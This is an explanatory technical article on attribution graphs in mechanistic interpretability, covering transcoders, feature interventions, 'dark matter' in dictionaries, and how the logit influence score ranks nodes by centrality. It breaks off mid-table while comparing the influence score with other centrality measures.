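# Attribution graphs and the centrality of features as a measure of functional importance

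## Features, dictionaries and the three meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the computations inside it. They look for circuits, which are small sets of connected internal components that account for a particular behaviour. To find circuits in a language model, they can use an attribution graph, a network diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the prompt, internal components called features, and possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to the next. Researchers score a node's centrality by how far it lies on many strong paths to the output, and they often treat a high score as a sign of importance. Does high centrality show that a feature matters to what the model does?

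### Inside a transformer

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and begins by converting each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write each layer as two additions, which in simplified form are:

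x_mid = x + Attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text. It gives each earlier token a score that sets how much of that token's vector to copy. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

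Both steps only add to the vector, so at any depth the vector at a position is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier steps have added. This sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed to another. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of being the next token.

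### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons are mostly a poor place to look for meaning in language models, because many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation that has shaped most of the later work. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore hold more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because a concept that is present makes others with overlapping directions look slightly present too. If each concept is rare, few occur together, so interference stays low and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false signals.

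Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to squeeze twenty artificial features into five numbers and then recover them. The features differed in importance, meaning how heavily the training penalised a mistake on each. When every feature was present all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network kept more than five, at first by placing two of them at opposite ends of the same axis. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, researchers looking for features inside a model should look for directions rather than neurons, and the clue to finding them is that each is active on few inputs.

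### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that follows up this clue. It approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here each d is a feature's direction, each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active on the input, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the gap between x and the sum and the total feature activity. The second penalty drives most of the activations to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responds to pictures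 of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

A sparse autoencoder decomposes the activation at one point in a model but doesn't show how the model computes the next activation from it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a survey on Neuronpedia, draw the same distinction between decomposing representations and decomposing computations, and circuit work needs the second. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. An experiment on one prompt may show that the surname feature activates the later one. It doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another prompt, or whether the Polish feature could be active elsewhere without activating the later one. Many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between the two features, so the strength of the connection changes with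 every input.

The transcoder avoids this by training on a different target. It takes the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output, again through a large set of features of which few are active at once. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, which it then adds to the output. Since the transcoder's features replace the MLP's neurons, the path from one feature to a later one no longer runs through any unexplained nonlinearity. The contribution is the earlier feature's activation times a number fixed by the weights, which can be calculated without running the model. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which vocabulary tokens connect to it most strongly. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so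 they identified it as a feature for mainly Polish surnames.

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes transcoders as extracting "input-invariant features", which is a little loose, because a feature's activation still varies with the input. Only the connections between features stay fixed, and only along paths that run through MLPs alone, as *DifFRACT* (2026) points out in adapting the method to an image generator. If a path includes attention, the researcher has to freeze the attention scores at their values for one prompt, and the resulting graph describes only that prompt.

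Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features, though the evidence comes from a small sample. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small research model, Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, with 8 doubtful cases in each group.

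*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which introduced attribution graphs in their current form, used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas features in a per-layer transcoder contribute only to their own layer. The paper acknowledges that either kind of transcoder can match an MLP's outputs on ordinary text while computing them differently. The graph therefore provides hypotheses that researchers must check in the original model.

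### Active, readable, important

The check is an intervention. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, gives a convenient formula for changing one feature in a residual stream h:

h′ = h + (α − 1)·a·d

where a is the feature's activation, d its decoder direction and α a multiplier that the experimenter chooses. At α = 1 nothing changes. At α = 0 the feature's contribution disappears, and this is ablation (some experimenters substitute a neutral value for zero). Other values amplify or reverse the feature, which is steering. Kendiukhov used 2 and 5, while Ameisen and colleagues often used −1, which turns a feature's contribution into its opposite. The experimenter then runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the original.

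Interventions let us distinguish three properties of features that are easily confused. A feature is active on a token if its activation there is above zero, which the dictionary gives directly. It is readable if a person or another model can describe what it responds to. It matters if changing it changes the output, which we can establish only by intervening.

Features can be less readable than their labels suggest. Templeton and colleagues tested specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) tested sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present. Features that looked clean on the first test fitted their labels less well on the second, and several features sometimes seemed to share a broad topic between them. Labels can also be wrong. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues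 at first took a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the text that tended to follow it. They caught the mistake only because arithmetic let them plot the feature's activity over every pair of two-digit numbers, which nobody can do for a feature about refusals.

A good label also doesn't establish what role a feature plays in a computation. Templeton and colleagues treat a feature's influence on behaviour as a separate claim from its specificity, and they warn against reading much into the existence of a feature for lying, since representing the concept of lying is different from lying. Similarly, when a model is asked for the total toll for three cars crossing the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge feature may be strongly active and easy to interpret but contribute nothing to the multiplication.

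Ablation can also understate a mechanism's importance. When several mechanisms push towards the same answer in parallel, removing one may barely change the output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if it is not strictly necessary. A large ablation effect is good evidence that a feature matters, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it does not.

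### Three things that "dark matter" can mean

No dictionary captures everything in a model. Researchers call what is left out "dark matter", a term borrowed from astronomy, but they do not all use it to mean the same thing.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean reconstruction error, which is the original activation vector minus the dictionary's version of it. Anyone can compute this error for any token. Ameisen and colleagues use the phrase in much the same way, for what their cross-layer transcoder fails to reproduce. Engels and colleagues tested whether the error matters by leaving all or part of it out of the running model and measuring how much worse the predictions got.

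In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic used "dark matter" differently, for features too rare for any dictionary so far to have extracted. A dictionary with 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and had information about its small coffee shops. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, so the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. Claude also had information about Olah himself, though no dictionary was near producing a feature for him. He added that there may be features for individual memorised passages, which would be more numerous and rarer still. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that first showed the brightest stars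 and now shows fainter ones, while most of the sky may stay out of reach.

The argument is informal, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the whole collection like remarks at a lab meeting. The argument assumes that each café has its own feature. If a model instead encodes a café as a combination of more common features (the neighbourhood, coffee, a first name), the number of features is much smaller. However, Engels and colleagues note an earlier finding by Templeton's group that fits Olah's picture. For cities, animals, foods and chemical elements, how often a concept occurs in text predicts whether a dictionary learns it. The natural test is to train a larger dictionary, or one on narrower text, and see whether the predicted features appear.

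Olah also remarked that rare features are less important because they are uncommon. That is true of importance averaged over all text, but an attribution graph covers a single prompt, and a rare feature could decide the answer to a prompt about a particular café.

Features that a dictionary has not yet extracted account for part of its reconstruction error, but apparently not all of it. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of increasing size and separated the error that shrinks as features are added from the error that remains. Extrapolating the trend, they expect some error to remain however large the dictionary becomes. If so, adding features would eliminate dark matter in Olah's sense but only reduce it in theirs.

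The phrase can also cover features that a dictionary has extracted but nobody can label. Kendiukhov, who does not use the term himself, reports many of them in Geneformer, a transformer that biologists apply to gene activity in single cells. A companion atlas, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), counted 82,525 working features across the model's 18 layers and matched 52.4% of them to at least one entry in five biological databases. The rest have no annotation. In the blind comparison on Pythia, only 1 transcoder feature in 50 was completely uninterpretable to readers. These figures provide little evidence about which model is more opaque, because the first comes from a statistical match against existing databases and the second from a person looking for a pattern in text. A gene feature may lack an annotation because biologists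 have not yet described the process it tracks.

An unlabelled feature is easier to experiment on than one no dictionary has found, because its direction is known and an experimenter can ablate or steer it. In an attribution graph, it has a node with arrows in both directions and receives a centrality score in the same way as a labelled feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. An unextracted feature has no node, and its contribution is probably mixed into nearby features or into the error nodes, which represent reconstruction error. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. If an unlabelled feature has a high centrality score, there is no label to help judge whether it is plausibly important, so the case for its importance rests on what happens when an experimenter changes it.

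## How an attribution graph joins features, shown on an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a small research model with 18 layers completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably took the initials from the words rather than recalling a memorised acronym. It produced all three letters at once, as the single token "dag" (a separate "Caps Lock" token handles capitals). The graph therefore has to show how the initials of three words were combined in one step.

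### Rewriting the model for one prompt

The construction begins with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features contribute to their own layer and all later ones. At layer ℓ, an encoder matrix E multiplies the residual stream x and gives one number per feature, called the pre-activation. A function called JumpReLU then sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

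Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it contributes to. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of features from layer 1 to layer ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ · a_1 + D_2→ℓ · a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

Here D_1→ℓ is the matrix of decoder vectors through which the features of layer 1 contribute to layer ℓ, and the matrices for other layers are defined the same way. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. An average of 88 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%.

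If we replace every MLP with the transcoder's estimate, we get a model made of features, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. They compared its most likely next token with the original model's on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The tokens matched on half of these prompts. Errors build up because those in early layers distort the inputs to later layers. With so many mismatches, we can't rely on the replacement model to explain why the original wrote "DAG".

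Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at each layer and position. They then add these differences back to the estimates as constants. They also fix the attention scores at their recorded values, along with the divisors used in normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to control its size. With these changes, every internal value and every output matches the original exactly.

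The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the features are good. A useless dictionary would match just as exactly, because the error terms would supply everything the features missed.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node:

- token nodes, one for the embedding (the starting vector) of each token in the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each feature at each position where it is active, so that a feature active on two words has two nodes;
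- error nodes, for the recorded errors at each layer and position;
- output nodes, for the logits of the most likely next tokens.

The open-source version of the method, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), includes the ten most likely next tokens by default, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability.

Edges run from tokens, features and errors to features and outputs. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

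A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, which is how much the target's pre-activation changes for each unit of source activation. The virtual weight is in turn

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t

with ℓ running from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's.

The first term, d_s(ℓ), is the decoder vector that the source feature adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ. The last term, e_t, is the target feature's encoder vector. Multiplying it by whatever arrives at the target gives the contribution to the target's pre-activation.

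The term between them, J(ℓ), is a Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives. It describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position reaches the target's position and layer. The calculation blocks all routes through other MLPs, leaving only the residual stream and the attention heads, which copy information between positions. J is the sum over all remaining routes from source to target. Steps along the residual stream leave the vector unchanged, while a step through an attention head multiplies it by the recorded attention score and by the head's OV matrix, a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore counts an effect as direct even if it passes through attention, provided that no other node lies in between.

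The formula sums over ℓ because each of the feature's contributions to different layers may influence the target, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains. The formula is simpler for token and error nodes because each contributes one vector at one place.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature on the word "Digital" has an activation of 3, and an attention head copies its contribution to the last position with an attention score of 0.5. Suppose also that the copied vector, before scaling by that score, has a dot product of 0.4 with the encoder of a second feature, for answers starting with D. The virtual weight is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the edge is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the second feature's other incoming edges add up to 0.7, its pre-activation is 1.3, and it is active if 1.3 exceeds its threshold.

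The general rule is

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

where h_t is the target's pre-activation and the sum covers all its incoming edges (if the dictionary's encoder has a constant term, we add that too). This follows because the residual stream is a sum of the token's embedding, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and an error. With the scores held constant, each attention output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier layers, which we can break down in the same way. Continuing back to the start, we can assign every part of the target's input to exactly one source.

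Without freezing, there would be no unique way to make this division. The effect of "Digital" on a later feature would depend on the attention score, which depends on the residual stream at both positions and therefore on many other features. The credit could go to "Digital" or to the features that directed attention to it. Freezing the score removes this ambiguity by leaving out the features that directed attention, so the graph shows what the heads copied but not why they attended where they did.

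Freezing also makes the calculation fast, because a single backward pass, which computes derivatives from the target back through the model, gives all the target's incoming edges. According to Hanna and colleagues, earlier methods either ablated each active feature in a separate run or used gradients to get faster but less accurate estimates.

However, the edges are exact only for the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. If we turned down the "Digital" feature in the original model, the attention scores, the normalisation and the transcoder's errors could all change, but the local replacement model keeps them constant.

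Even on the prompt itself, the two models may reach the same values in different ways. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this chain to a few features in layer 1 that contribute directly to all later layers. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits part of the mechanism if the original model does reinforce the two concepts in turn.

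### From "Digital" to "DAG"

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. In the acronym graph, three main paths remain, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

Features active on "Digital" have positive edges to features labelled "say D_", which promote answers whose first letter is D (the underscore stands for any letter). Features active on "Analytics" likewise have positive edges to "say _A" features, which promote answers whose second letter is A. Both paths feed "say DA_", which feeds "say DAG", which raises the logit of the output token. "Group" supplies the last letter by a similar path. In the steps from a word to its letter, attention heads copy information from the word to the end of the prompt, where MLPs amplify it.

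Each group also has an edge directly to the output, through attention heads alone. Two other sets of features contribute to the output by representing the context rather than a letter. One is active inside acronyms, and the other is active after an N at the start of an acronym. The model needs something like these features to continue with initials at all, and to leave out the N already in the prompt.

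The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention can't show.

### Grouping features by hand

Each label in this account refers to a group of features. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word "digital" in different capitalisations and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore combine them into one unit, which they call a supernode.

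Researchers choose the groups by hand. Depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism, they combine features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs, or have similar edges. In general, the members of a group should promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors or by their connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

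The features in a group don't all have to be cleanly interpretable. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the group for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The researchers included it because it was relevant on that prompt. This is a reasonable way to describe one completion, but the label describes what the group contributes there, not what each feature represents in general.

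Dictionaries often divide what looks like one function among many features, so some grouping is hard to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Larger dictionaries tended to have more specialised features. Dividing a function this way must also affect any score given to individual nodes. If six features together promote an initial D, each may look less important than their shared function.

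### Inhibiting the groups

Ameisen and colleagues tested the acronym graph in the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by multiplying each feature's activation by −1, then measured the total activation of every other group and the change in the output.

A feature can contribute to many layers. If an experimenter changed its contribution at every layer during an ordinary run, some of the effect could be counted twice, because the change in an earlier layer may already have altered activity in a later one. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model recompute only the layers after the range. They keep the attention scores from the undisturbed run.

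The results broadly matched the graph. Inhibiting the features for a word reduced the activity of the features for its initial. Inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" made the "say DA_" group less active, as we would expect if that group combines the two letters.

The first of these results is weaker evidence than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this kind of experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it uses the same decoder vectors, encoder vectors and frozen attention as the edge. Effects further along the path are a better test, because the original model's MLPs have to pass the change on. The response of "say DA_" is therefore more informative than that of "say D_". The effect sizes also call for caution, because for each group the experimenters chose the range of layers that lowered the output's logit the most.

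Inhibiting "say _A" or "say DA_", two groups in the middle of the path, at −1 barely changed the logit of "dag". Part of the reason is that "say _A" consists of a single feature, while groups such as "say D_" have six. "Say _A" also influences the output mainly through "say DA_". When Ameisen and colleagues increased the strength to −5, inhibiting "say _A" had an effect. But a feature's activation can never be negative in a normal run, so even −1 puts the model in an artificial state, and −5 is far more extreme. The stronger experiment shows that "say _A" can influence the answer, but it gives little evidence of how much the model depends on "say _A" when it writes "DAG".

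"Say DA_" is central to the path, so its small effect is harder to explain. The edges that bypass it, from the words and letters to the output, may be enough to preserve the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that features capture only part of the mechanisms they take part in, which would explain why the researchers so often have to inhibit features strongly to change a model's prediction.

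### Connections that hold across prompts

The acronym graph explains one completion. Lindsey and colleagues describe such graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The general method may differ substantially from what the graph shows. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Graphs for individual sums instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of digits. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders may break up such geometric structures, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

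To get a more general picture, we could ignore individual prompts and compare the weights of the features themselves. If a source and a target are active at the same position, part of their connection runs straight along the residual stream, and its strength per unit of activation is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight as well, so it is easily confused with the w in the edge formula, which also includes attention. We can call the general version V:

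V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)) · e_t

The weight V(s→t) from a source feature s to a target feature t is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers between them. On a particular prompt, the edge equals a_s · V(s→t), where a_s is the source's activation, plus attention's contribution. V alone would miss the most distinctive steps in the acronym graph. The "Digital" features are active on the word itself and the "say D_" features at the end of the prompt, so the connection between them runs entirely through attention. V could describe only the later steps, such as the one from "say D_" to "say DA_".

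Interference is a more general difficulty. Superposition makes the features' vectors overlap, so almost every pair of features has some virtual weight between them. The weight can be large even if the two features are never active together, in which case it probably doesn't affect what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and many connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

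They then examined 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens of text. Even among extreme positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the rare texts on which a connection is used.

Attribution graphs largely avoid interference, because a graph for one prompt contains only the features active on that prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this was their team's main reason for studying attribution graphs.

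For weights that hold across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues propose a correction called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). It multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together:

TWERA(s→t) = (E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]) · V(s→t)

E is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens on which the target is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears. For the game-name feature, TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as those to another game-name feature and to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

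A drawback of this correction is that it reorders the connections as well as removing interference. If one pair of features has a virtual weight of 5 and a co-activation factor of 0.01, and another has a weight of 0.05 and a factor of 20, the first connection is a hundred times stronger by raw weight, but the second is twenty times stronger by TWERA (1 against 0.05). Ameisen and colleagues did find many tiny virtual weights with high TWERA values. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that TWERA also depends on the texts used to measure co-activation, which makes it less reliable as a description of the model's weights alone.

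TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a value of zero, as it does for pure interference.

Later work suggests there is no simple way to separate useful weights from interference. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how individual virtual weights in a trained transformer affect the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. At every size, some weights lowered the loss and others raised it, so discarding the small ones wouldn't work.

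*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared ways of ranking the weights in a toy model of interference designed by Olah and colleagues. For each ranking, it kept the top weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss. A ranking learned by training did best, and at some cut-offs the reduced model had a lower loss than the full one. TWERA and the raw weights did worse. This tested the paper's own method in a very small model, but it judged each weight by what happened when others were removed, which neither V nor TWERA does.

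Another option is to study a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most virtual weights between these features made sense. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed features for sums ending in 5, whichever numbers were being added.

### The open tools and the models they cover

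Researchers outside Anthropic can also build these graphs, but only for models that have suitable dictionaries. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of the circuit-tracer library in May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, its website for exploring the features of open models. Visitors can enter a prompt, get a graph, group its nodes and change the activations of features without writing code. At first Neuronpedia could generate graphs only for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, but Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by the middle of June.

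The library's coverage has grown since then. In May 2026, the page for version 0.5.0 in the public index of Python packages, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, listed these models:

| Model | Size (parameters) | Dictionaries available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (Google) | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 (Meta) | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 (Alibaba) | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
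| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20 billion | cross-layer |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer |

The Gemma-3 models need a slower, experimental version of the software. Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 have only per-layer dictionaries, so their graphs are likely to contain more of the long repetitive chains seen in the Copenhagen example. With the same number of features, a cross-layer transcoder takes more compute to train than per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,844 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them.

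Other groups have used the tools to repeat and extend the original findings. Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma-2-2B names the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times the value they have on a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. As with the acronym, a clear result required interventions well beyond normal activity. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the same edge formula to a version of Gemma-3 that accepts images as well as text.

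Attribution graphs that include nodes for attention cover part of what frozen attention leaves out. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. For each attention node, Neuronpedia lists the features that made the model attend from one position to another. In an acronym graph, such a list could show whether "National" helps direct attention to the other words, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect.

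## How the influence score measures centrality

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes of an attribution graph by logit influence to decide which ones to keep. This score, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the output's explanation runs through each node. On long prompts, they also use the ranking to choose which parts of the graph to compute. If an important feature's score is too low, a researcher may never see that feature.

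### From edge weights to a score

The calculation starts from the edge weights, which are positive where a source raises its target and negative where it lowers it. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each weight, then divide it by the total of all the absolute weights into the same target:

A_ts = |edge from s to t| / sum of |edges into t|

Each target's inputs now add up to 1, and A_ts is the fraction of target t's input that comes from source s. If a feature receives +3 from one source and −1 from another, the fractions are 0.75 and 0.25. The paper also allows setting negative weights to zero first, which would make the fractions 1 and 0.

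These fractions form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The matrix covers only direct connections. Multiplying it by itself adds the indirect ones, because the entry of A² for t and s is the sum of A_tm · A_ms over every possible intermediate node m, which takes in all the two-step paths. A³ covers the three-step paths, and so on. Adding everything together gives the influence matrix:

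B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. Edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop, and the series stops after a finite number of terms. The expression on the right is the usual formula for the sum of a geometric series, which lets a computer include every path without listing them.

The last step selects the paths that end at an output. Let w be a vector that contains each output token's probability and a zero for every other node. Then

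influence = wᵀB

The influence score averages the rows of B that belong to the output tokens, weighted by each token's probability. If the model gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%, a feature's contribution to the first is weighted more than twice as heavily as its contribution to the second.

The pseudocode in the appendix to *Circuit Tracing* multiplies on the other side, as B·w. It also puts targets in rows, as above, and outputs have no outgoing edges, so the product as written is zero for every node. This looks like a slip, because the main text describes the average over rows. Anyone who implements the score from the pseudocode has to transpose B first.

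In earlier work on transcoder circuits, Dunefsky and colleagues also scored a node by summing the attributions of paths that began at it. They extended paths one step at a time and kept only the strongest at each length, whereas the matrix version includes every path.

### A random walk back from the output

A graph with six nodes is enough to see how the score behaves. It has one output L, three features P, Q and R, one token E and one error node X:

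- L takes 0.5 of its input from Q, 0.3 from R and 0.2 from P.
- Q takes 0.9 from P and 0.1 from X.
- R takes 0.6 from P and 0.4 from X.
- P takes all its input from E.

Q and R each have a single route to the output, so their influence is 0.5 and 0.3. P has three routes and X has two:

P: 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.83

X: (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.17

E supplies all of P's input and feeds no other node, so it also scores 0.83. Of the three features, P has the weakest direct edge to the output but the highest influence, because most of what Q and R pass on comes from P.

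A random walk backwards from L gives the same numbers. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs with a probability equal to that input's fraction. It goes from L to Q half the time, and from Q to P nine times out of ten. It ends at a token or an error node, since neither has any inputs. P's influence is the probability that the walk reaches P, which is 0.83.

This works for any attribution graph. The product of the fractions along a path is the chance that the walker takes that path, and B adds these chances. Without loops, the walker can't visit a node twice, so the sum is a probability. If there are several outputs, the walker's starting point is selected at random according to their probabilities.

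Every walk ends at a token or an error, so the scores of the token and error nodes add up to 1 (here 0.83 + 0.17). The scores of all the nodes add up to more, because one walk visits several nodes. In this graph the total is 2.63, the average number of steps in a walk. We can't read P's 0.83 and Q's 0.5 as separate portions of the explanation, because the walker visits both on 45% of walks and at least one on 88%.

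How a dictionary divides a function also changes the scores. Two parallel features that split Q's effect equally would each score 0.25. Three features in a chain that produced the same effect, each passing all of it to the next, would each score 0.5. The Copenhagen features form such a chain, so with per-layer transcoders a single function can take several high places in the ranking.

The statistician Leo Katz proposed a similar measure, Katz centrality, for social networks in 1953. It also sums over paths of every length, but it multiplies a path of k steps by αᵏ, where α is a small constant. This discount keeps the sum finite in networks with loops. Attribution graphs have no loops, so the influence score can omit the discount (α = 1), and a long path counts as much as a direct edge if the product of its fractions equals the edge's fraction.

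PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, also uses a random walk. An imaginary surfer follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page, and a page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. If the surfer instead followed the arrows of an attribution graph backward, made no random jumps, and returned to the output at the end of each walk, the time spent at each node would be proportional to its logit influence.

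### Degree, betweenness and what flows through a network

Influence is one of many possible measures of centrality. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) computes others on attribution graphs to find "hub" nodes. According to *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, the sociologist Linton Freeman reviewed the published measures in 1979 and reduced them to three basic ideas: degree, closeness and betweenness. Degree and betweenness are the most useful to compare with influence.

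A node's out-degree is the number of edges that leave it. Its betweenness depends on the shortest paths between all other pairs of nodes. The node gets one point for each pair whose shortest path runs through it, or a fraction of a point if several shortest paths tie and only some of them do. Freeman's version applied to networks without arrows, and White and Borgatti (1994) extended it to directed ones. In the six-node graph, the three measures give:

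| Node | Influence | Out-degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (feature) | 0.83 | 3 | 3 |
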